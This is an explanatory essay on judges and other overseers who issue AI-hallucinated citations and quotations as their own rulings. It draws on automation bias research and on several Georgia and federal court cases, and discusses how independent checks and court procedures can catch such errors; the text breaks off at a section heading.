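# When Overseers Issue AI Errors as Their Own Work

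## What it means for an overseer to adopt an AI error

In September 2025, a trial court in the US state of Georgia issued an order denying a convicted woman a new trial. The order cited court cases that do not exist, as Land (2026) recorded in *Payne v. State* when the state's Supreme Court vacated it. A prosecutor had drafted most of the order with AI software, and the judge had issued it.

An overseer is a person, body or AI model whose job is to check work or decide on it. Judges, peer reviewers, auditors and programmers who review colleagues' code are all overseers, and part of their job is to catch other people's mistakes. Overseers issue authoritative outputs, which are documents or decisions that others rely on because of who issued them. Examples include court orders, peer reviews, audit reports and approved code changes.

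A hallucination is false content that an AI model presents as fact, such as a court case or quotation that does not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition that includes misleading as well as inaccurate information. The wider definition is useful for describing errors in legal citations, because some citations name a case that no court decided, while others name a real case that does not support the writer's point. Land found both kinds of error in the Georgia order.

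An overseer adopts an AI error when it issues a false AI-generated statement as part of its own authoritative output. It can do this without having used AI itself or knowing where the text came from. For example, a judge who signs a lawyer's draft adopts whatever is in it, because the signature turns the lawyer's text into the court's.

Showing that an overseer adopted an AI error means establishing that the statement is false, that an AI model generated it and that the overseer issued it. The AI origin is usually the hardest to establish. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, an earlier Georgia divorce case, the trial court's order relied on two cases that do not exist. Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeal court that irregularities in one lawyer's filings suggested generative AI, but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order. We therefore know that the cases are fake and that the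 order was signed, but can only infer that AI was involved. In *Payne*, by contrast, the prosecutor admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI and had not verified the citations.

Two other situations look like adoption. In the first, the overseer only fails to stop somebody else's error. If a lawyer's brief cites an invented case and the judge overlooks it but rules on other grounds, the judge has missed an error, but the court has not issued a false statement. Similarly, a peer reviewer who recommends a paper without noticing an invented reference in its bibliography has let the authors' error through. If the reviewer instead complains that the paper ignores an important earlier study, and an AI tool made that study up, the reviewer has adopted an error. Code review is closest to the boundary between missing an error and adopting one, since the approved change is itself the authoritative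 output. A reviewer may approve an AI-written change that is described as including a safeguard the code lacks, and so vouch for a safeguard that doesn't exist.

The other situation is AI use without error. Land noted that the Georgia Supreme Court has no rule against lawyers' responsible use of AI software, and Watkins quoted a federal court's 2023 remark that using a reliable AI tool for assistance is not inherently improper. An overseer can draft with AI, check every statement against its source and issue a document with nothing false in it. So counts of judges who use chatbots, or of peer reviews that a detector attributes to a model, measure AI use, not how many errors occurred or how many an overseer adopted.

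### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines, often in aircraft cockpits, long before people could use chatbots for legal research. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that this bias can cause. People make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

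Her simulated flight task illustrates the difference. Participants watched gauges and a map while an automated aid announced events and recommended responses. They made an omission error if a gauge moved into its red zone, the aid didn't announce it, and they did nothing. They made a commission error if the aid announced a red gauge and they pressed the button even though the gauge read normal. Participants made both kinds of error, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid sometimes failed.

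For an overseer who works with AI text, the error of commission is the more obvious danger. For example, a judge might copy a false citation from an AI summary of the law without looking it up in the database of real judgments open in the next window. Omission can also end in adoption. A judge might sign a draft containing a false statement because an AI citation checker flagged nothing. In that case, the false statement came from whatever wrote the draft, and the checker failed to catch it.

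Skitka also asked how errors of commission happen. People may never look for other information, which she called a "short-circuited analysis", or they may see the contrary evidence and give it less weight than the machine's advice. The difference matters for the design of a check, because showing overseers the source may help those who would not have looked for it, but will do much less for those who see it and still prefer the machine's version.

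In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts, affects teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. This is compatible with Skitka's earlier finding that teaching people about the bias reduced their errors of commission, though not their errors of omission, because reducing errors does not eliminate them. Complacency, the slack monitoring of a machine that usually works, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. If that also applies to courts and journals, a heavy caseload is part of the problem, and a conscientious overseer can still be susceptible.

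This can happen even when the aid is good. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reported that people without an aid outperformed people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Bengio and colleagues also describe automation bias in work with current AI systems, and say that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

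Not every adopted error comes from automation bias. A judge who signs a lawyer's draft without knowing that AI produced it is relying on the lawyer. Courts relied on lawyers' drafts before AI could write them, though how often those drafts contain invented cases may have changed. Alberdi et al. (2009) made a related objection to the term "over-reliance", arguing that it reflects a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support, and that the favoured remedies, training and changes of procedure, do not address all the causes.

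### How a check fails

It helps, then, to ask what the overseer actually did before issuing the document, and to leave the psychology for afterwards.

A check is skipped when someone is supposed to verify the citations and nobody does, perhaps because each person involved assumes that another has. The prosecutor's affidavit in *Payne* describes a skipped check at the drafting stage.

In a nominal check, the overseer reads the draft, finds the argument sensible and the citations in good order, and signs without looking at the sources. Hallucinated citations easily survive this because their form is right. Watkins found an invented case in the lawyer's brief, *Johnson v. Johnson*, with a volume number, a page number and the year 2009, and nothing on the page showed that it was invented. The appeal court searched for it by name, by citation and by what it had supposedly decided, and found nothing.

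A delegated check is one that the overseer handed to an AI tool. Delegation can work if the tool retrieves the real judgment and compares it with the draft. It fails when the tool's answer is wrong and the overseer issues the document without checking further. The weakest version is to ask the model that wrote a citation whether the citation is genuine, since the answer may come from the same faulty associations that produced the citation. If the overseer handed the check to a human assistant instead, the next question is whether the assistant skipped it, made it nominally or passed it to an AI tool.

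A fourth possibility is that the overseer made a real check, but it missed the error. If a clerk looks up every case in a draft to confirm that it exists, that check goes to a source and will catch an invented case. It will not catch an invented holding attributed to a real case, which only shows up when somebody reads the judgment. Of the eleven bad citations that Watkins counted in the brief in *Shahid*, seven were to fictitious cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point, so a search for existence alone would have passed those four.

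These failures are hard to tell apart from outside. The signed order looks the same whether the judge read every case or none, so classifying a failure usually takes an admission, a working file or an inquiry. Classifying it is worth the effort because the remedies differ. A rule that somebody must check addresses a skipped check, but it does little about a clerk who already checks diligently for the wrong thing.

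### What a second check adds

Institutions that worry about relying on one checker tend to add another. Bengio and colleagues define defence-in-depth as using several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, the others remain in place. This works only if the checks are independent, meaning that each goes back to the source and does not rest on an earlier check or on the same AI output.

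An example with invented numbers shows how much a second, independent check can help. Suppose an AI model drafts a court order with 30 citations, each with a 10% chance of being false. A checker catches 80% of the false citations and replaces them with sound ones, which lowers the chance that a citation is false from 10% to 2%. A second checker, equally skilled and working independently, catches 80% of the remaining false citations, which lowers the chance to 0.4%.

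A single invented case is enough to make an order an embarrassment, so the chance that at least one false citation survives matters more than the 0.4% rate for each citation. If each citation has a chance r of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are sound is (1 − r)³⁰, and the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − r)³⁰. For r = 0.004, this is about 11%.

If the second checker trusts her colleague's initials on the draft, she reads it only for style and signs it. The error rate stays at 2%, and the chance that the order contains at least one false citation is about 45%, the same as if only the first checker had signed.

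An intermediate case between these two arrangements is a second checker who does honest work but tends to make the same mistakes as the first, which are called correlated errors. If she misses 70% of the false citations that the first checker missed, then 70% of 2%, or 1.4%, of the citations remain false, and the chance of at least one false citation is about 34%.

| Checks on the draft | Citations still false | Expected number in 30 | Chance of at least one |
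|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3 | 96% |
| One | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Two, the second trusting the first | 2% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Two, with correlated errors | 1.4% | 0.42 | 34% |
| Two, independent | 0.4% | 0.12 | 11% |

Testing the second checker alone would not reveal the correlation. She can miss 70% of the false citations that her colleague missed and still catch 80% of all false citations, provided she misses only 7.5% of those her colleague caught. Each checker's overall catch rate can be the same whether or not their misses are correlated, so the correlation appears only when somebody compares which items each of them missed.

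Two checkers can miss the same error for ordinary reasons. A false holding attributed to a real case is harder for everyone to detect than a case that does not exist. The checkers may also use the same AI tool or start from the same AI summary. Adding a second person does not guarantee fewer errors either. In one of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than people working alone.

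The example treats each citation as a separate draw, but in real cases a skipped check lets through every false citation in the document at once. A checker who catches every false citation in four orders out of five and never opens the fifth still catches 80% on average. Only about 19% of his orders go out with a false citation, compared with 45% for the checker who misses errors at random, but those orders contain about three each. A second checker with the same habit would reduce the 19% to about 4% if each skipped orders at random, independently of the other. If she skips the same orders he did because they carry his initials, the figure stays at 19%.

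### Why readers stop checking

People know to be cautious about a lawyer's brief because it comes from one side, the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for faults in it, and the judge has a duty to test it. When the same sentences reappear in a court order, readers no longer have those reasons for caution. They rely on the order because a court issued it, and the point of having a court decide is that they need not redo its work.

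Readers' trust in the order is reasonable given what they can see. In the invented example, a reader who assumes that the judge checked competently expects 0.6 of the order's 30 citations to be false. If the judge skipped the check, the expected number is three. The signature looks the same either way, and nothing shows which sentences the judge wrote and which came from a lawyer or a model. The reader therefore trusts the previous checker, as earlier checkers did.

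The law formalizes this trust. Watkins explained that appeal courts presume that trial courts follow the law, but that a party may rebut the presumption. In *Shahid* the wife rebutted it by pointing out that both cases cited in the order denying her petition did not exist. The person harmed by the order therefore had to find the error herself. An error like this remains in place when a litigant cannot afford to appeal or does not think to look up a judge's citations.

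An adopted error can still be corrected, as it was in both Georgia appeals, but the correction comes later and takes more work. Land complained that the false citations had sidetracked the Supreme Court from the merits of a murder appeal and taken up significant time and resources. The federal court that Watkins quoted feared a further harm, that future litigants might defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity. Land advised trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, on the understanding that AI may have helped to write them. That moves the check back to before the judge signs the lawyer's draft.

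## Georgia trial judges who signed orders containing lawyers' false citations

US trial judges sometimes sign orders that lawyers wrote. After a hearing, a judge may ask the winning side to draft the ruling. The judge can sign this draft, called a proposed order, edit it or write something else. Once the judge signs it, a "prepared by" note on the last page may be the only evidence that a lawyer wrote it.

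Having the winning lawyer draft the order saves the judge time. A county judge may have hundreds of open cases and one or two lawyers on staff, while the winning lawyer already knows the record and has researched the law. Little can go wrong in routine matters. A judge of the Fulton County Superior Court, in Atlanta, requires a proposed order with any motion for more time to exchange evidence, and that order needs little more than a new date. But an order that rejects a convicted person's arguments for a new trial contains pages of legal reasoning, written by a lawyer who wants it to survive an appeal. If the lawyer took citations from an AI tool without checking them, the judge may be the last person who can catch false ones before they become part of a ruling.

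### *Shahid v. Esaam*

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and served his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means printing a public notice instead of delivering the papers to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not made a reasonable effort to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases. Watkins later wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that none of the seven appears to exist. The trial court denied Shahid's petition in an order that cited two of them and stated that Lynch had prepared it.

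Looking up any one of the seven would have exposed the problem before the judge signed. Instead, Shahid had to raise it on appeal. Lynch did not answer the point, and eleven of the fifteen citations in the brief she filed were bad. She also argued that the appeal court could not review the judge's findings because Shahid had not supplied a hearing transcript. This is normally a strong argument, but the two invented cases had rebutted the presumption that the judge followed the law.

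In June 2025 the appeals court set aside the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allow for a frivolous motion.

The court inferred that Lynch had used AI partly because 73% of the citations in the brief were bad. Watkins called this rate consistent with research in which older language models gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. This is weak evidence, because the researchers measured answers to questions, not citations in briefs, and a dishonest person could also fill a brief with bad citations without AI.

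### *Payne v. State*

In *Payne* the Supreme Court made the prosecutor produce her draft order, so we can follow the false citations from her brief to the judge's ruling.

A jury convicted Hannah Payne in December 2023 of murdering Kenneth Herring, whom she had followed after he drove away from a traffic accident. She asked for a new trial. According to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026), her appeal lawyers argued that her trial lawyer had not understood that he could also argue citizen's arrest and defence of others. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the motion in a brief of 2 May 2025 and two more that August.

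Leslie later explained in an affidavit how the false citations got there. The affidavit is part of *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney*, the State's response to the Supreme Court by District Attorney Tasha Mosley and Leslie (2026). Leslie had combined ordinary legal research with AI tools. Some of what the tools produced was real and correctly summarized, and she assumed that the rest was too. Research on automation bias would predict this kind of trust in an aid that is often right. For the last of the three briefs, the tools gave her sound new citations, but she also copied bad ones from her earlier filings.

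The trial judge, Jewel Scott, heard the motion on 6 August 2025 and then told Leslie to prepare an order. On 28 August Leslie emailed a 37-page draft to the judge, the judge's staff attorney and Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman. On 12 September the court filed a 33-page order denying the motion, with a note that the court had reviewed and edited Leslie's text. Leslie identified revisions on 23 pages, but Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* found the same number of citations in the draft and the order.

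An opposing lawyer is supposed to be a safeguard against false citations, but Fleischman had the draft for two weeks before the court filed the order and, like the judge, missed the errors. He later apologized to the Supreme Court and said he sometimes does not read every case his opponent cites.

The Supreme Court raised the problem itself at oral argument on 18 March 2026. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026), Chief Justice Nels Peterson let both sides finish, then told Leslie that the trial court's order contained at least five citations to cases that do not exist and at least five more to cases that do not support the point, including three invented quotations. Leslie replied that she did not believe the citations were hers, because the order she prepared had since been revised. Peterson pointed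 out that the nonexistent cases were in her first brief.

Two days later the court ordered the State to explain nine of the citations. It also demanded the proposed order and all communication with the trial court about it, according to *Appellant's Motion for Direct Supplemental Production* (Fleischman and Steel, 2026). All nine citations are in the proposed order, which rules out the suggestion that the trial court's revisions were to blame.

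| What was wrong | Cases among the nine | What the draft used them for |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Reynolds*, *Harbuck*, *Jones*, *Hughes* | The test for ineffective lawyers, the timing of a citizen's arrest, and the claim that a missing jury instruction did no harm |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | *Manzano*, *Durden*, *Lang* | The claim that a general instruction on justification covers citizen's arrest |
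| The case is real but does not support the point | *Nelson*, *Davis* | When a citizen's arrest instruction is required, and the limits on deadly force |

Some of these false citations would have been easy to miss because the law around them was right. The draft cited *Reynolds* as the Georgia case that adopted the test in *Strickland v. Washington*, a real 1984 US Supreme Court decision that every criminal judge knows. A judge who recognized the test had little reason to look up *Reynolds*. The three invented quotations were more dangerous because they all had Georgia courts saying that a separate instruction on citizen's arrest was unnecessary, and the lack of that instruction was one of Payne's main complaints.

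The count of nine bad citations in the judge's order is a minimum. Leslie's affidavit listed twelve more in her three briefs to the trial court, with one case, *Rumph v. State*, appearing twice. Bloomberg Law's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) gave the total as 21, but that figure mixes errors the judge adopted with errors that may have stayed in the briefs. Land, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, confirmed two further bad citations in the judge's order, bringing its total to at least eleven. One was *Bryant v. State*, which Leslie had listed as failing to support her point and which appears not to exist. The other, *Hamm v. State*, was missing from her list, even though the state's highest court had ordered the review.

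Leslie also withdrew nine authorities she had cited to the Supreme Court in December 2025. Four of them were also in the draft order.

On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court admonished Leslie and the District Attorney's office, and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. To return, she must complete twelve extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the use of AI. The court vacated the order denying Payne a new trial and told the trial court to issue a new order that contains no false citations and is not prepared by either side's lawyers. It did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial, so her motion went back to the trial court nearly eight months after the order denying it.

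Justice Shawn LaGrua, joined by Justice Verda Colvin, dissented in part. She agreed with much of the opinion but would not have admonished District Attorney Mosley, because a district attorney has to be able to rely on her staff and Mosley had already apologized and disciplined Leslie. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, because Leslie filed the papers on the office's behalf.

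### The judge's share of the fault

There is a reasonable case for blaming the lawyers alone. They were the ones sanctioned in both appeals, and Leslie swore that she alone was responsible for the failure to verify. Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, and a judge who had to assume that any cited case might be invented would get through far fewer hearings. LaGrua's point that the District Attorney must be able to trust her staff also applies to the trial judge, who should be able to trust a prosecutor with more than 22 years in practice and no disciplinary record.

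But this only explains why a judge would believe the draft. The order stated that the court had reviewed the draft, but searching for every case would have shown that five do not exist, so the review cannot have included such a search. It looks like a nominal check, in which somebody read closely enough to rewrite passages and shorten the text but did not check the authorities. This is an inference, because the Supreme Court put its questions to the State's lawyers, and its opinion contains no account from the judge or the staff attorney of what they did.

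The court's remedies also weigh against the view that only the lawyer was at fault. In advising trial judges about proposed orders, the court assumed that careful review can catch such errors. It also barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the new order, when barring Leslie would have been enough if she were the only problem, though it may also have wanted to avoid appearing to favour one side. Still, the court only encouraged careful review. Land did not say how many citations a judge should look up or whether a clerk should read the passages, and the court did not reprimand the trial judge. It expressly left the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which handles complaints about Georgia judges, free to take its own view. In a ruling on a trial court's invented precedents, an Indian court went further and referred to misconduct.

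The better reading is that the lawyer created the errors and the judge adopted them, and that each failure needs its own remedy. Suspending Leslie does not prevent a judge from signing another lawyer's draft that contains false citations.

The draft in *Payne* cites just over 50 different cases, and a law clerk might need a full day to read the relevant passage of each. A spot check would take much less time. Eleven of the citations were bad, so a clerk who picked five cases at random and read the passages would have had about a 70% chance of finding at least one. With ten cases, the chance rises above 90%. If the clerk confirmed only that the ten cases exist, the chance of finding at least one of the five invented cases would be about two in three.

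Checking a sample of citations cannot establish that an order contains no false ones. If only one of the 50 citations were false, a sample of ten would miss it about four times in five. But finding one invented case is reason enough to send the whole draft back, and a clerk who read ten passages would seldom approve a draft as bad as the one in *Payne*.

### A special master who looked up the cases

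In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, false citations nearly made it into a ruling. The federal court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. He had to decide whether the insurer could withhold internal documents as privileged. His sanctions order and earlier orders are on file with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), so we know how he checked and what he found.

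Wilner received the plaintiff's ten-page brief at about noon on 14 April 2025. Its authorities persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up on the legal database Westlaw. The brief attributed a long passage that strongly favoured the plaintiff to a 1985 decision, but the decision did not contain it. He searched for another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation and then by party names, and found nothing. At about four o'clock he asked the lawyers to check both. Two hours later they filed a new version with both passages replaced, and a lawyer told him that the originals had been "inadvertently included".

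The new version still contained about half a dozen errors. Wilner learned this only because he was not satisfied with the explanation, ordered the lawyers to say under oath whether they had used AI, and required one of the two lead lawyers to review every citation personally. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to write an outline and had sent it to a second firm without mentioning AI. The second firm based the brief on it, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way. Wilner struck the plaintiff's briefs, denied her the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the bogus material had almost ended up in a judicial order, which he called the "scarier outcome".

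He avoided adopting the false citations partly because he was curious about the cases and looked them up. His first search caught two of about nine errors, and if he had accepted the corrected brief, he could still have adopted one of the others. Once a checker finds one false citation, the rest of the document needs checking. The author's own corrections are a poor substitute for that check, as Leslie's incomplete list also suggests.

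Wilner's task differed from the Georgia judges', so greater care may not be the only reason he caught the false citations. He was going to write his own ruling, which gave him a reason to read the authorities he meant to rely on. A judge with a finished draft can sign it without reading any of them, and a judge who has asked the winning side for an order has usually already decided. Wilner also had a single dispute in front of him and was paid for his time. Dealing with the false citations cost about $26,100 in fees, most of the sum the firms had to pay. County judges with crowded calendars cannot spend that much time on every brief. Still, the comparison suggests that a judge who writes the ruling is more likely to notice an invented case, which is a practical argument for the Supreme Court's ban on party-drafted orders when it sent *Payne* back to the trial court.

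### Certificates from lawyers

Georgia judges have responded mainly by placing more requirements on lawyers. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025), issued eleven days after the decision in *Shahid*, applies to proposed orders as well as briefs in Schwall's division of the Fulton County Superior Court. Anyone who uses AI to prepare, draft or review a filing must name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation exists and supports the point it is cited for. A judge may strike a filing that breaks the rule or refer the lawyer for discipline, and lack of time or technical skill is no excuse.

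After *Payne*, a second Fulton County judge, Emadi (2026), adopted almost the same wording for his own division in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*. The judges of Cherokee County, north of Atlanta, cited *Payne* when they introduced a similar requirement, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

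A certificate is meant to prevent the kind of skipped check that Leslie admitted. It gives the lawyer a last-minute reminder, and the threat of perjury adds a reason to be careful. The Fulton wording also covers both kinds of false citation, so a lawyer who had only confirmed that the cases exist could not honestly sign it.

Neither Schwall nor Emadi says that the court will look up any of the certified citations. If nobody does, the judge has only the drafter's word about her own work. Requiring a certificate can get an honest drafter to check her citations, but it doesn't add a second, independent check. It may also do harm if a judge who used to look up a few cases stops because the drafter has certified them.

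The rules also apply only to people who use AI, and presumably only to those who know they have used it. In *Lacey*, the lawyers at the second firm did not know that an AI tool had produced the outline. Under the Fulton rule, they could have filed the same brief in good faith without a certificate. Requiring a certificate with every proposed order, whether or not AI was used, would close that gap. But a lawyer's certificate cannot cover text that comes from the judge's own staff, as happened with two US federal judges.

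Courts could make the certificate easier to check, for example by requiring a link from each citation to the opinion in a recognized legal database. A clerk could then open ten of them in a few minutes and look for the quoted words. Copies supplied by the lawyer would be less reliable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 federal case that Watkins quoted, the lawyers had submitted entire fake opinions, with quotations and citations that ChatGPT had made up.

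## Two US federal judges whose staff used AI in draft rulings

A lawyer's certificate does not guard against false text that comes from the judge's own office. On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges in unrelated cases, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out that parts of it were made up. In both cases, a member of the judge's staff had used an AI chatbot, but neither judge said so until October, after a senator had asked.

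A federal judge's office, called chambers, usually has a few law clerks, many of them recent graduates, and sometimes student interns. They research the law and write drafts for the judge to revise and approve. The judge signs text that someone else wrote, as with the party-drafted orders in Georgia. But a clerk has no client to favour, and no opposing lawyer sees the draft before the court files it.

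### *In re CorMedix Securities Litigation*

CorMedix is a New Jersey drug company whose main product, DefenCath, is meant to prevent infections from catheters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve it in 2021 and 2022, and the company's share price fell by more than half each time. Investors sued, alleging that executives had misled them about the chances of approval. CorMedix asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the suit, and on 30 June 2025 his court issued an opinion refusing.

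Investors do not have to prove fraud at that stage, but they must allege facts strongly suggesting that the executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter, and many of the opinion's errors concerned it. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* listed the errors, drawing on a letter by Andrew Lichtman, the company's lawyer. The opinion cited three decisions as support for the investors, but in each case the court had dismissed the suit that investors brought.

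| Decision | What the opinion said | What the decision did |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* (2024) | Applied a doctrine that lets courts assume a company knows about problems with its core products | Rejected the investors' arguments under that doctrine |
| *In re Intelligroup* (2007) | Held executives liable for signing certifications while knowing of serious failures in internal controls | Declined to infer knowledge from the certifications |
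| *Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon* | Found that access to internal emails and memos supported scienter | Rejected the scienter arguments and did not discuss emails or memos |

The *Stichting* citation also gave a New York court and the year 2021, but the decision it seems to refer to came from New Jersey in 2025. This is the closest the opinion came to citing an invented case. The opinion also attributed at least five quotations, including "classic evidence of scienter", to decisions that do not contain them.

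The opinion falsely attributed two more quotations to the defendants. The lawsuit was about whether the company's statements were false, and nobody had alleged that it made these two. One quoted the chief executive, Joseph Todisco, as saying that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". According to the replacement opinion, Neals (2025), the investors alleged that someone at a conference asked Todisco whether the company had addressed all the FDA's questions, and he answered "yes, yes". The invented quotation is close enough to this that a reader who only roughly remembered the complaint could easily accept it.

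All three misreported decisions helped the side that won. The invented quotations in *Payne* also supported the winner, but an advocate had written that draft. In this case, the drafter had no obvious reason to prefer the investors. A likely explanation is that the chatbot supplied the misreported decisions when somebody asked it for authority supporting a conclusion that chambers had already reached.

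Lichtman wrote to the court on 22 July, three weeks after the opinion came out, and said that CorMedix was not asking for reconsideration. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day as "entered in error" and had it removed from the docket, the court's public list of filings and rulings in a case. He issued a new 60-page opinion on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the suit.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

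Mississippi's House Bill 1193, passed in 2025, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. A group of teachers, students, parents and organizations challenged it that June. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, which stops the state from enforcing a law while the court considers a longer ban on enforcement.

Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, listed the errors that an appeal court later found in the order. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties and, as defendants, two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, including "critical race theory". It claimed without evidence that three colleges or universities had already cancelled programmes because of the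 law. It also cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who appear nowhere in the record and may not exist.

Most of this false content concerned the lawsuit itself, whereas the false citations in Georgia concerned earlier cases. A clerk who looked up every citation in a legal database would have missed nearly all of it. To catch it, someone had to compare the order with the complaint, the statute and the list of filings. The state's lawyers knew who the parties were, and they reported the errors within two days in a motion the plaintiffs did not oppose.

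Wingate granted the motion on 23 July and replaced the order. The new version was stamped 20 July although Wingate signed it on 22 July, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The original was no longer on the docket.

The replacement still cited a case that does not exist. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that they could not find *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of a federal appeal court. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the state's motion had listed wrong parties, unsupported allegations, false quotations and missing declarations, but no invented case. The judge's chambers seems to have corrected what the state complained about without checking the rest. The special master in *Lacey* would have made the same mistake if he had accepted the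 lawyers' corrected brief.

Also on 28 July, the state asked Wingate to restore the original to the docket and explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August, writing that the errors were "clerical" and that no further explanation was warranted. Later that month he granted a preliminary injunction, which would block the disputed parts of the law until the case ended, and the state appealed.

### The judges' account of the missing review

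The lawyers in these cases had no practical way to make a judge explain himself. Christina Frohock, a law professor whom Vance and Bose interviewed in July, predicted that nobody would learn what had happened unless an appeal court demanded an explanation. But Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. They replied two weeks later through the Administrative Office of the US Courts.

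In his letter, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the *CorMedix* decision. The intern had no permission, told nobody, and broke both the law school's rules and a chambers policy against generative AI that Neals had until then given only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. He did not say that the clerk had broken any rule on AI.

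These admissions make the AI origin of the errors far more certain than in *Shahid*, where the appeal court could only infer it, but they don't trace each error to a chatbot. Using ChatGPT for legal research would explain the misreported decisions in *CorMedix* but not, on its face, the invented company statements. The intern may have used ChatGPT for more than research, or a person may have introduced those statements. Wu reported in *Federal judges using AI filed court orders with false quotes, fake names* that both judges had attributed the errors to AI, but in their letters the judges put the blame more on people. Neals called the release of the opinion "human error", and Wingate named a "lapse in human oversight" as the root cause.

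Both judges said that every draft in their chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but that in these cases an early draft reached the docket before any of this review. If so, the false content got through because review was skipped, not because a reviewer missed it.

This account is plausible, since an unnamed person had already said much the same about *CorMedix* in a news report from that summer, which Grassley (2025) quoted in his letter to Neals. But the judges' letters corroborate each other less than they seem to, because they are dated a day apart and share whole sentences, including the statement that this was "a draft that should have never been docketed". The judges, or somebody advising them, evidently worked from the same text. The letters are unsworn, and neither judge said who had put the draft on the docket or whether he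 had read it before it went out.

Even if the account is accurate, we can't judge from it how good the normal review is. A reviewer might have caught every error, or might have read two fluent drafts and approved them. We do know from the letters that a ruling could take effect without any review, and that chambers did not notice. The *CorMedix* opinion stood for three weeks until a lawyer wrote in. AI may make this kind of accident more likely, because a draft written with a chatbot can look complete on the first day, whereas an unfinished draft used to have gaps and notes in it.

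Wingate's explanation fits *Cousins* less well. He issued the corrected order in response to a complaint about errors, so it was not an early draft posted by accident. Either the reviewers missed a case that a single search would have exposed, or chambers skipped the standard review again, three days after the first failure. Wingate does not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although Vance and Bose had published their doubts about it twelve weeks earlier.

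### New procedures in the two chambers

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is a good check against invented cases such as *Cousins*, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It would also have given Neals the real text of *Dang* and *Intelligroup*, but someone would still have had to read far enough to see which side won.

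Printing cases would not have caught most of the errors in Wingate's own order. The second clerk can find missing declarations and wrong plaintiffs only by checking the filings, and Wingate did not say that the clerk has to do this. A summary of the docket from the same AI tool would be a poor substitute, since it could repeat the draft's errors.

Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing, pending permanent guidance from the Administrative Office. He also said he had strengthened his review process, but gave no details. A written ban is clearer than an oral one, but the intern had already disregarded two policies. Someone who uses ChatGPT against the rules is also unlikely to tell the reviewer which passages to check most carefully. Reviewers therefore have to assume that any draft may contain AI text, even if the policy forbids it.

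The ban's limits are also unclear. Neals distinguished generative AI from ordinary research tools that now have AI built in and that staff cannot avoid. Both judges noted that their citation-checking tool is one of these. Wingate wrote that his clerks review and verify the tool's output, and Neals wrote that his clerks are instructed to do so.

Neither judge named the tool or described what its AI does, so it is unclear whether the tool compares each citation with the real judgment or relies only on a language model's assessment. Either way, clerks may miss errors in citations the tool passes because they trust it, and a tool that checks citations will not flag an invented plaintiff.

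The simplest fix would be a rule that nobody can file a ruling until a named reviewer and the judge have both approved that exact version. Neither letter describes such a rule. Without one, a second clerk's review can be skipped in the same way as the first.

### What counts as a clerical error

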